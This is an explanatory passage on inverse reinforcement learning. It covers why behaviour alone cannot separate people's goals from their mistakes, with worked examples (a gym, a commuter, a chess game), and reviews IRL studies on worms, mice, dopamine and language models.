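The obvious remedy is to build known facts about people into the behavioural model. One natural candidate is hyperbolic discounting, which fits human choices better than exponential discounting in many experiments and allows people to change their minds as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30, each one step after the last. With discount weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it is better than going home, which is worth 0. But once the person has joined, continuing with the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and they would rather go home.

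An agent with exponential discounting would never plan to pay for a membership and then leave. A learner that assumes exponential discounting would have to explain such behaviour as noise, or as a liking for memberships. A hyperbolic model can give the right explanation, but it can't rule out the wrong one. Suppose the person doesn't foresee the change of mind. Now compare the true rewards with a second set, in which joining is worth 1, exercising −1, and the benefits nothing:

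| | True rewards | Alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Value of joining, when deciding whether to join | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, once at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan, judged from the start | Join and exercise | Join and go home |

Going home is worth 0 at both points, so the two sets of rewards predict the same choices, with the same frequencies if the person is noisy. But they differ on what is best for the person. A machine that optimised the alternative rewards would buy the membership and skip the exercise, which is worth −1 under the true rewards, when it could have achieved 1. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents that discount in any way other than exponentially, behaviour doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy, even if the learner has the right behavioural model and unlimited data. With exponential discounting and Boltzmann noise, a correct model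 was enough to recover the whole ranking in the original environment. Making the model more realistic can therefore reduce the error from misdescribing how people choose, but increase the ambiguity about which policy is best.

People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers cases such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. One of the paper's models assumes only that her average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. A system learning her preferences can then do almost as well as she does by recommending whatever she chose last. If she has lost 100 units in total over 10,000 films, this strategy loses at most 101.

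But that is imitation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that under this assumption no algorithm is guaranteed to recover the rewards themselves. For any algorithm, there is some viewer for whom its average error never shrinks to zero. Once a viewer has settled on thrillers, her choices show that she likes them best but not how she would rank the other genres.

The other model assumes that she makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on estimates of her own preferences, and that these estimates converge on the truth. Counting her choices then does recover the rewards, with an average error that goes to zero, provided the learner knows β and the sum of all the rewards. Her early mistakes affect the counts less as she makes more choices. Neither model would help with the commuter, who never corrects her belief about the road.

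The learner has to infer her beliefs as well as her preferences. Economists have a framework for this. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people choose according to what they believe each action will lead to. But analysts often estimate these beliefs from what actually happens, which assumes that people's beliefs are correct.

Suppose the commuter thinks that if the short route is closed, having to turn back will cost her 4 units compared with taking the long route from the start. If she puts the chance that it is open at q, and prefers an open short route to the long one by u, then turning onto it is worth qu − 4(1 − q) relative to the long route. Her choices show only that this total is −2.94, so the value of u depends on q:

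| Her estimate of the chance that the short route is open | Her preference for the short route, when open |
|---|---|
| 100% | −2.94 |
| 50% | −1.89 |
| 25% | 0.22 |
| 21% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 6.6 |

The original learner assumed the top row, but the 21 per cent row is correct. An analyst could work this out by asking her about the road, or by watching her after a radio bulletin had convinced her that it was open. The analyst couldn't work it out from her trips alone, because every row predicts that she takes the long route 95 per cent of the time.

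## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

The difficulty of separating the commuter's beliefs from her preferences is one case of a general result, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and so contains all of a person's skill, biases and false beliefs. A behavioural model such as Boltzmann rationality is a guess at the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens when the learner has no such guess and must infer the planner and the reward together. They assume the learner is given the person's exact policy, so there is no sampling error.

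### A lost game of chess

Nina is playing chess and could get a draw by repeating her last few moves. She attacks instead. The attack would win if her opponent had no bishop in the far corner, but he does, so it loses.

The natural explanation is that she wanted to win and overlooked the bishop. It isn't the only one:

| Nina's planner | Reward for a win, draw, loss | Value of attacking, as she plans it | What a machine with this reward would play |
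|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks the bishop, picks the highest value | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | Draw |
| Sees the whole board, picks the highest value | −1, 0, 1 | 1 | Attack and lose |
| Sees the whole board, picks the lowest value | 1, 0, −1 | −1 | Draw |
| Attacks out of habit, whatever the reward | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Either |

A draw has a value of 0 in every row, and every row predicts that Nina attacks. She might be a perfect player who wants to lose, perhaps because her opponent is a child. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward gives a player who wants to win and always picks the worst move. Nina might also have no goal.

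Suppose the learner also watches a game in which the bishop is gone, and Nina attacks and wins. This rules out a perfect player who wants to lose and a player who wants to win but always picks the worst move, because both would have taken the draw. A perfect player who hates draws would fit both games, until Nina accepts a draw that she could have avoided. But the learner can repair these explanations. If it rewards the perfect player for making Nina's moves, that player fits every game she will ever play. A planner that picks the lowest value also fits them all if each of Nina's moves has a reward of −1, as does a habit consisting of the complete list of her moves, with no reward at all. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs of planner and reward degenerate.

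The natural explanation is that Nina wants to win, overlooks the bishop and picks the move with the highest value for that goal. She would also play exactly the same way if she wanted to lose, overlooked the bishop and picked the move with the lowest value for that goal.

### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann first show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to define a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. Nina's games are therefore compatible with a desire to win, a desire to lose, or any other goal. Most of these planners are absurd, but nothing in the data counts against them, because they all predict her moves perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

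A learner that can't rule out any reward function can guarantee almost nothing about its performance. Whatever it does, its regret under some candidate is at least half of the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest regret is 2. A learner that commits to one action risks the full 2, while one that tosses a coin risks only 1. Tossing a coin is the best it can do, and that doesn't require observing anyone's behaviour.

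Observing behaviour in more environments helps resolve ordinary ambiguity about the reward, but it doesn't separate goals from mistakes. In the two rooms, a working door and a jammed one were enough to determine a reward because the learner knew the planner, so each environment constrained the reward alone. When the planner is also unknown, the learner can explain the behaviour in each new environment by changing the planner instead of the reward. The mirror-image pair fits without any change, because a reversed planner applied to a reversed reward gives the original policy in every environment.

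Even if a learner assumes that people plan perfectly, extra observations don't settle what they want, because the learner can always explain an apparent inconsistency by drawing a finer distinction in the reward. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah worried that a machine might see someone eat cake and conclude that they don't care about living long. Filan objected that the machine would also see them put on a seatbelt. Shah replied that a learner that assumed optimal behaviour would then infer that people mind dying in violent accidents but don't mind dying from the effects of eating cake.

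### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

Scientists face the same difficulty whenever several theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't reliably rule out a planner that wants to lose and plans backwards, even though such a planner sounds needlessly complicated.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Suppose the shortest program for Nina's complete policy has 1,000,000 bits. Running any planner on a reward that together fit her behaviour also generates this policy. If the instruction to do so takes 50 bits, no pair that fits can be shorter than 999,950 bits. If turning the policy into a habit with zero reward takes another 50 bits, this degenerate pair has at most 1,000,050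 bits, which is within 100 bits of the simplest pair that fits, whatever that pair is. The same reasoning applies to the planner that is rewarded for making Nina's own moves. The mirror image of the natural explanation needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

The proof depends on the language in which the programs are written. The result is false, for example, in a language where the single character "0" stands for the natural explanation and everything else takes millions of characters. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as running a planner on a reward or reversing a sign take short programs. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Still, a language designed to make the natural explanation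 short would assume the answer in advance.

A more serious weakness is that pairs "within 100 bits" of each other can still differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of only 10 bits makes the shorter pair about a thousand times as probable as the longer one. If the natural explanation were the shortest of all, Occam's razor would select it. Physicists similarly reject a list of every event that ever occurs, even though it fits the observations as well as any theory, because the laws and starting conditions together are so much shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion therefore also requires the natural explanation of human behaviour to be well above the minimum length, which they argue for but label a conjecture.

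Part of their argument is that the natural explanation has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. But any program that reproduces people's behaviour has to contain those effects, whether or not it labels them as mistakes, so only the labels add length. If brains worked by feeding goals into a planner, the shortest program for the behaviour might already contain the goals and the planner as separate parts, and the labels would add almost no length.

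Their better evidence is that people disagree about which choices are mistakes. When Slovic and Tversky studied a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles in 1974, participants differed over which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If the boundary between a taste and a mistake depends on culture, or on which argument a person heard last, it is unlikely to follow from the shortest program that produces the behaviour.

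Even if the conjecture is wrong, the mirror image remains a problem in at least some languages. Control engineers minimise costs rather than maximising rewards as IRL researchers do. In a language built around costs, the shortest description of Nina might pair a planner that minimises a function with a function that gives wins the lowest value. A machine that maximised this function as if it were a reward would try to lose.

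Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the habit with zero reward, which runs about as fast as the policy. Asking only for a simple reward function favours a reward of zero, and asking only for a simple planner favours one that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Some people have suggested that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. A learner could meet that requirement by attributing Nina's moves to habit in half of the positions and to a liking for those moves in the other half.

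### Perfect prediction without a goal

In a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion without the theorems. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano thought it was wide open.

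Nina's table is enough for a machine to play exactly as she does, including the attack that loses. To play better on her behalf, the machine needs a way to identify which of her moves to discard, and the table doesn't mark them. Christiano says the model of people's errors "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair", because it determines where the machine should depart from what the person would do.

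This also explains why ordinary machine learning can't supply the error model. Developers normally choose between models by checking which predicts new data better, but Nina's mirror images all predict equally well. As Steinhardt and Evans point out, nobody observes a person's values directly, so developers can't check the models against those either. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we attribute beliefs and desires to something to predict what it will do, and can drop the attribution if the predictions fail. When the purpose is to find preferences so that a machine can satisfy them, good predictions don't show that the attribution is right.

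Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is nearly correct. The exception doesn't cover tasks such as designing a city or running a company, where people would most want a machine to do better than they do. He doubts that cognitive science will supply the model of errors that these tasks need. The most principled answer to what the brain optimises might be reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue for them. The question might also turn out to be poorly defined.

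### Adding assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner can still separate goals from mistakes, but that it needs what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. The three standard behavioural models are assumptions of this kind. Steinhardt and Evans's second learner could infer Alice's procrastination and her goal together only because they had put hyperbolic discounting on its list of possible planners.

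Researchers still supply such assumptions by hand. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) allows for people who neglect some features of a task when they demonstrate it to a robot. It uses one set of reliability values for ordinary demonstrations and another for demonstrations given after someone has drawn the person's attention to the neglected features. The values come from tuning on simulated human feedback, not from the behaviour of the person teaching the robot.

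Normative assumptions can also concern what goes on inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that loses only if he has four tens, and he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She might want money and expect to win because the odds favour her, or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. Now suppose we could read the program that Alice runs. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both versions call, but they seem to have different goals. Inferring those goals from the programs assumes that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, which is hard to check in software and harder in a brain, where the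 variables have no labels.

Anyone who replies in this way accepts that behaviour alone is not enough. The assumptions come from the researcher's judgement, from psychology or from knowledge of how the agent works, and the learner's conclusions are only as good as those assumptions. Observations can rule out some of them, as Nina's second game ruled out the perfect player who wants to lose, but they can't show that the surviving assumption is better than its mirror image.

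### Learning the mistakes where the goal is known

If a learner were given people's true rewards for some tasks, it could infer how they go wrong there and correct for this in other tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea with simulated people in 14-by-14 grid worlds, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The six kinds of simulated person were an optimal one, a short-sighted one, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, one that overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one that underestimated it. A version of each with Boltzmann noise brought the total to 12.

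The learner modelled the planner with a neural network that takes a grid and a reward function as input and outputs a policy. One method trained the network to reproduce 7,000 policies from their known rewards, then froze it and searched for the rewards that best explained another 1,000 policies. A second method, which had no known rewards, first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies.

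Both methods assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The method without known rewards also assumes that people are close to optimal, so it starts from an optimal planner. Shah and colleagues also ran it without that starting point. The table shows how much true reward a perfect planner earned using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum, and how often the learner correctly predicted the person's actions after the walls in the grid had moved. Both columns are averages over the 12 people.

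| What the learner assumed or knew | True reward earned | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People are optimal | 67% | 59% |
| People are Boltzmann-rational | 80% | 59% |
| Rewards known for some tasks | 90% | 60% |
| People are close to optimal | 86% | 61% |
| Only that people plan alike across tasks | 3% | 69% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. The learner with the fewest assumptions predicted all 12 people best but inferred the worst rewards, so anyone choosing a learner by its predictions would have picked the wrong one. Its rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum for each person, as one would expect if the network had accounted for all the behaviour and the rewards contained no information about the person.

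The methods with stronger assumptions beat both standard models on average, but Shah and colleagues were disappointed by how much performance they lost by using a neural network as the planner. When the person was optimal, a learner with an exact planning algorithm earned 98 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the method with known rewards. They concluded that the benefit of learning biases was small next to this loss. Their figures suggest a less pessimistic conclusion for noisy people, since the same exact algorithm earned only 9 per cent when the person was Boltzmann-rational and averaged 72 per cent over all 12. Better networks would reduce the loss, but the methods would still need their assumptions.

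Known rewards helped less than Shah had expected, and in the interview with Filan he called that version of the experiment unrealistic. Filan suggested making it more realistic by paying people in lottery tickets, as economists can. Two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning that one does, so they should be worth twice as much even to someone who values a second thousand pounds less than the first. This still assumes that people want to win the lottery, which is a safe assumption but one based on prior knowledge of people rather than on their choices.

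Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks, since people may think differently about different kinds of task. Someone's mistakes with lottery tickets may reveal little about their mistakes in choosing a career. The researchers' test was also easy, because, as Shah told Filan, a learner did well if it found the square with the highest reward.

### How people manage it

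People infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Nearly anyone who watched Nina's game would say that she had missed the bishop. A critic might say that this would be impossible if Armstrong and Mindermann were right.

Armstrong and Mindermann draw the opposite conclusion. The theorem applies to people too, so people who agree on an explanation of behaviour must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching it. The natural explanation feels simple to us because we make those assumptions without noticing, just as recognising a face feels simple until somebody tries to program it. The reply concedes that the inference needs a model of human thinking, but suggests that a machine could build one by learning what people regard as mistakes from what they say about each other.

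What people say would be useful evidence, but the theorem still applies, because speech is behaviour too and Christiano's table already includes it. If Nina groans and says "I didn't see the bishop", the natural explanation is that she is telling the truth, but a Nina who wanted to lose and planned backwards would groan at the same moment and say the same words. To treat her remark as evidence of what she wanted, the machine has to assume that people usually mean what they say and know why they acted, an assumption most of us would accept.

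The shared model also fails where a machine would most need it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values. Because everyone knows the aim of chess, people agree that Nina missed the bishop, but they agree much less about whether a friend who turned down a promotion made a mistake.

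Shah told Filan he was fairly confident that learning a reward function from human behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly wouldn't work. If a machine were asked to design a city, he expected it to read books on the subject, survey the future residents and check its plans with the person who had asked. When Filan suggested that watching people do the task might make up a fifth of this, Shah said he had imagined much less.

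## Reward functions inferred from real animals and people

Researchers who use IRL on living animals don't know the true reward function, but they can check an inferred one in three ways. They can test whether it predicts behaviour that the learner hasn't seen, compare it with an independent signal such as a recording from the animal's brain, or run the same algorithm on a simulated agent whose reward they wrote themselves. Good prediction is weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct. Among the learners that Shah and colleagues tested on simulated people, the one that predicted behaviour best was the worst at inferring rewards. Recovering a known reward is the most direct test, but a simulated agent usually chooses in the way the algorithm assumes, and an animal may not.

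### Worms on a temperature gradient

The roundworm *C. elegans* seeks out the temperature at which it last had plenty of food. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) raised worms at 20°C, then put 80 to 150 at a time on a plate that had no food and was warmer at one end. They tracked the worms for an hour on each of three temperature gradients, which together ran from 14°C to 26°C.

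A worm doesn't know where it is on the plate, so the researchers described its state by the temperature around it and how fast that temperature is changing. Their behavioural model starts from p(s′ | s), the probability that a worm would move from state s to state s′ if it had no goal and just kept crawling. A worm with a goal moves with probability

π(s′ | s) ∝ p(s′ | s) exp(v(s′)),

where v(s′) is the total reward the worm can expect from s′ onwards, minus the cost of steering. The cost of each step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from p. It has the same role as the entropy bonus in the maximum causal entropy model, except that the worm pays for departing from its natural crawl instead of for being predictable.

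Anyone who knows p can work out v from the worms' movements, up to a constant, and then calculate the reward of each state. Potential shaping is no longer a problem, because the reward depends only on the state and p provides a baseline. But the inferred reward now depends on p. Suppose a worm moves somewhere warmer on 60 per cent of its steps and somewhere cooler on the rest. If it would have moved each way equally often without a goal, it prefers the warmer state by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If it would have moved somewhere warmer 60 per cent of the time even without a goal, it has no preference. Yamaguchi and colleagues assumed that a worm without a goal keeps its direction apart from random disturbances, and chose the size of the disturbances that gave the most accurate predictions. Recordings of ordinary worms can only partly test that assumption.

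For well-fed worms, the inferred value was highest at a steady 20°C. Below 20°C, these worms favoured rising temperatures, and above it, falling ones. They also tended to crawl along lines of constant temperature. Worms that had starved at 20°C valued that temperature less than nearby temperatures, and ignored whether the temperature was rising or falling.

The researchers ran several checks. For fed worms, a function of both temperature and its rate of change predicted unseen movements better than a function of temperature alone. In simulations with a known value function, the algorithm recovered the agent's strategy well. A constraint that made similar states have similar values helped, cutting the squared error by 88 per cent. The researchers also shuffled the temperature records to make 1,000 artificial datasets, and neither of the fed worms' two habits appeared as strongly in them (p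 < 0.001).

The most independent evidence came from worms without AFD neurons, which earlier experiments had found to encode the rate of temperature change. These worms moved toward the cold, and their inferred function no longer depended on the rate of change. Removing either of two other types of neuron made little difference. These results support the claim about what information the worms use, but they don't measure how much a worm values being at 20°C. The method also failed to explain when worms make sharp turns, which occupy far less of the record than steady crawling.

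### Mice with more than one goal

Rosenberg and colleagues (2021) let two groups of 10 mice roam a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth branches like a tree and has 127 positions, with water at one of them. One group had restricted access to water beforehand. A single fixed reward function describes these water-restricted mice badly, because they head for the water, drink, and then leave.

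Ashwood, Jha and Pillow dealt with this in 2022 by letting the reward change over time. In their method, dynamic IRL, the reward at each moment is a weighted sum of a few maps of the labyrinth, and the weights drift gradually as the animal becomes tired, sated or curious. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues instead assume that a mouse has a few separate reward functions, called intentions, and switches abruptly between them. They also assume that the mouse is Boltzmann-rational under each intention. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which intention was active at each moment and estimating each intention's reward function from the moments assigned to it.

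Zhu and colleagues fitted both methods to 200 journeys by water-restricted mice and 207 by the others, and held back 20 per cent of each set for testing. The switching method predicted the held-back journeys better in both groups. For the water-restricted mice, it found one reward function that led straight to the water, usually active early in a journey, and another that led back to the entrance, usually active later. For the other mice, it found one that kept them wandering and one that took them back to the entrance. The water restriction provides a crude independent check. As expected, the method found a reward function that led to the water only for the mice that were short of it.

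Zhu and colleagues suggest that mice's goals change in steps rather than gradually. The comparison between the switching method and the gradual one doesn't isolate that difference, because the two methods also solve the basic IRL problem in different ways. In a simulated 5-by-5 grid, the switching method predicted better even when each method had only one reward function.

The simulated agent had two known goals, to reach a destination or to give up and go back, so the researchers could also measure the error in the values computed from the inferred rewards. For reaching the destination, the agent's main goal, dynamic IRL had an error of 2.97 at its best setting, compared with 5.58 for the switching method. For going back, dynamic IRL did poorly and the switching method had an error of 6.39. The switching method predicted behaviour better, so choosing a method by its predictions would have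 meant choosing the one with the larger error on the main goal.

A second experiment shows how this approach interprets mistakes. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the spouts swapped roles once a mouse was choosing correctly at least 75 per cent of the time. In 64 sessions, Zhu and colleagues found that two or three intentions fitted about equally well, and chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically:

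| Intention | What the mouse does | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stays after getting water, switches after getting none | 86% |
| Disengaged | Stays after getting water, chooses at random after getting none | 64% |
| Exploration | Switches whatever happened | 56% |

A mouse that chooses at random after a failure may want something other than water, or it may want water and not be paying attention. The algorithm can't represent the second explanation because it assumes that the mouse plans equally well under every intention, so any lapse in planning shows up as a change of goal. The same ambiguity arose in Nina's chess game, where failing to notice a bishop and wanting to lose could each explain the same move.

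Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, describe each reward function as a weighted sum of shared motifs, which are features of states and actions that their method learns from how one state leads to another. The same motif can contribute to several goals, and several motifs can be active at once. In a simulated 3-by-3 grid with nine tasks, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones.

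Wang and colleagues also applied the method to mice in a labyrinth the same size as Rosenberg's. The true reward is unknown there, so they substituted reward functions inferred separately for seeking water, seeking home and exploring. The recovered rewards peaked near the water and the home cage. To compare the recovered and substitute rewards, they drew an idealised map that puts all the reward at the water or at home, or spreads it evenly for exploring. The recovered and substitute rewards each had a correlation of about 0.4 with this map, which they took as evidence that the two match. This evidence is weak because two sets of values that each have a correlation of 0.4 with a third can have any correlation with each other from −0.68 to 1.

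For mice moving freely in a cage, Wang and colleagues did not recover a reward, because their formula for it is practical only when states and actions are discrete. The motifs still distinguished real movements from mismatched ones better than three rival methods did. In macaques' drawings, the motifs also matched 87 per cent of the strokes in unfamiliar figures to strokes the monkeys had practised. So a model can describe an animal's behaviour in detail without explaining what the animal is trying to achieve.

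### Inferred rewards and recorded dopamine

Markowitz and colleagues (2023) recorded dopamine levels in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region, while mice explored an arena that offered no explicit reward. They found that a simulated agent with this dopamine signal as its reward reproduced the order of the mice's actions. A learner that sees only this order should therefore be able to infer a reward that resembles the dopamine signal.

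In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) tested this on 159 sequences of behaviour from the same dataset. They used 10 short behaviours, such as grooming and sniffing. They treated the current behaviour as the state and the next one as the action, which gives 100 state-action pairs.

Dopamine varies from one occasion to the next, even for the same combination, so Wu and colleagues treated the reward for each combination as random and tried to infer its whole distribution. This is impossible under the standard behavioural models, because only the average reward affects behaviour in them. Wu and colleagues instead assumed that the animal dislikes risk, and in most of their experiments they modelled it as judging a plan by the average of the plan's worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

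The first test of the method used a simulated agent with two goals, one of which gave a variable reward. The agent chose the reliable goal on 9 out of 10 journeys, and from these journeys the method correctly inferred that the other goal's reward varied. But an agent that didn't mind risk and liked the other goal less could have made the same 10 journeys, so the inference depends on assuming that the agent dislikes risk.

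For the real mice, the correlation between average inferred reward and average dopamine was around 0.3, so a straight-line relationship would account for about 9 per cent of the variance. Methods that inferred a single fixed reward for each combination did worse. The inferred distributions were also closer in shape to the dopamine distributions than those from a Bayesian method were. This comparison of shapes was not fully independent, because the researchers had chosen a family of lopsided distributions after earlier work showed that dopamine signals are lopsided.

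A correlation of 0.3 is hard to judge, because correlation poorly measures whether two reward functions agree. In the two rooms, R1 and R2 rank all policies identically, yet the correlation between their four rewards is −0.62. Wu and colleagues claim only that, given their assumptions, their method finds a reward distribution compatible with the behaviour, not the unique true one.

Dopamine may also not measure reward itself. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite evidence that it reflects reward prediction error, the difference between what an animal gets and what it expected. In reinforcement learning, the prediction error for a step from s to s′ is

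r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward and V(s) is the total reward the animal expects from state s. This is potential shaping with V as the potential.

The coffee drinker shows what that would mean. Someone in the kitchen expects a total of 3.05, and someone holding a full cup expects 5. If everything goes as they have learned to expect, the prediction errors are:

| Event | Reward | Prediction error |
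|---|---|---|
| The machine produces a cup | −1 | 0.45 |
| The machine jams | −1 | −4.05 |
| Drinking the coffee | 5 | 0 |

A learner whose inferred reward matched this signal perfectly would rank every policy correctly in the original kitchen, but would assign no value to the coffee itself. It would make the same mistake with the thermos as the robot that inferred its owner enjoyed running the machine. If striatal dopamine is a prediction error, matching it can't show which of the shaped rewards is the true one, and a low correlation with it doesn't show that the inferred reward is wrong.

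### People and language models with known goals

With people, an experimenter can set the goal and check whether the IRL algorithm infers it. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that most IRL studies of human behaviour use tasks designed around a specific objective, so the results are rarely surprising. In Hong and colleagues' test with 10 Lunar Lander pilots, for example, the only unknown was the position of the landing pad.

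Researchers can also check an inferred reward by testing whether a machine that optimises it performs well. In early work on a radio-controlled helicopter, researchers inferred a reward from an expert's flying and used it to train a controller that flew the helicopter by itself. The Google Maps model passed a similar test at a far larger scale. Both rewards were useful for the task people were already doing, but that doesn't show they captured the people's reasons.

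Language models allow a stricter test, because developers can train one on a known reward and check whether IRL recovers it. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for five reward models. The IRL method used answers from the language model before and after training to learn a score that picked out the trained model's answer from a group. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two agreed on which of two answers was better 84 to 88 per cent of the time. When a new model was trained on the recovered reward, a judge preferred its answers to the original's 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that they were equally good. The rank correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of answers to 0.89 with 50,000, and further data brought smaller gains. These conditions favour IRL, because the standard training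 objective has the same mathematical form as the behavioural model and the trained model could be compared with its untrained version. Researchers cannot make that comparison for a person, because they have no version of the person from before they acquired their goals.

The table shows which checks the studies of animals and people passed. A dash means that the study's main results don't include that check.

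| Study | Subjects | Predicted unseen behaviour | Matched an independent signal | Recovered a known reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Worms | Yes | Partly, through the removal of neurons | In simulation |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mice in a labyrinth | Yes | Partly, through water restriction | Partly, in simulation |
| Wang and colleagues | Mice in a labyrinth | – | – | In simulation, with a correlation of 0.96 |
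| Wu and colleagues | Mice in an open arena | – | Correlation of about 0.3 with dopamine | In simulation, with a correlation of 0.92 for total reward |
| Hong and colleagues | People playing Lunar Lander | – | – | Yes, but only one number |

In the animal studies, the evidence on the effect of data size comes from simulations. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of journeys by their simulated agent, up to 1,024. With more journeys, the switching method's predictions became almost as good as those of the agent's true policy, while dynamic IRL's improved only slightly. The same test on a real mouse could show how prediction improves with more data, but not how close the inferred reward is to the true one.

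### How biological rewards differ from the textbook kind

The textbook reward function is fixed and depends only on what the learner can observe. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, describes human rewards as likely to have many parts, depend on context and bodily state, and change over time. Each of these features causes a different error in a learner that assumes one fixed function.

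The brain generates its own rewards, and it can attach them to things that merely predict something the animal needs. The fed worms sought 20°C on a plate with no food, apparently because they had learned to associate that temperature with food. A learner that observed only their behaviour on the plate would infer that worms value 20°C for its own sake. A machine that optimised this reward would keep the worms at 20°C even if they were starving.

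When parts of a reward always occur together, a learner cannot tell from behaviour how much each part is worth. Suppose a mouse's nest provides warmth worth 2 and food worth 1. The learner can infer that the nest is worth 3, but any division between warmth and food fits the mouse's behaviour. If the learner assigns all 3 to food, the error does no harm as long as the nest provides both. But if warmth and food are later separated and the mouse can have only one, a machine that optimises the learned reward will choose the food, with a regret of 1.

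When an animal's preferences depend on its bodily state, a learner that ignores that state can infer a preference the animal never has. For example, suppose a mouse can go to water or to its nest. It prefers the water by 2 units when thirsty and the nest by 2 units when not. If it is thirsty on 70 per cent of occasions and Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, it goes to the water 65 per cent of the time. A learner that ignores thirst will infer that the mouse prefers water by 0.63 units. More data won't correct this error, because the estimate converges to 0.63. A machine that optimises the inferred reward will always send the mouse to the water, which leaves it 2 units worse off than the nest would whenever it isn't thirsty.

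Experiments can make this error worse, because researchers often deprive animals of water or food so they will work for it. The inferred reward is then that of a thirsty or hungry animal. A fixed reward function gives the hundredth drink the same value as the first, even though each drink reduces the value of the next for an animal that regulates its own body.

The learner can avoid some of these mistakes by including thirst in the state, if someone can measure it, or by inferring several reward functions, as Zhu and colleagues did. Both approaches give it more to infer. In the labyrinth, with 127 positions and four actions, each extra reward function adds 508 numbers, and potential shaping leaves 127 of them undetermined by behaviour. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes IRL as limited to small state spaces under assumptions that probably don't hold. The animal studies fit that description,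 though the Google Maps model shows that IRL can work in larger state spaces.

Change over a lifetime puts a limit on how useful old data can be. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options that they like about equally, with β = 1, and their preference shifts steadily by 0.001 units from one choice to the next. A learner can estimate the current preference by treating it as constant over the most recent choices. Using more choices reduces the sampling error, but it also makes the estimate more out of date:

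| Choices used | Typical sampling error | Error from outdated choices | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

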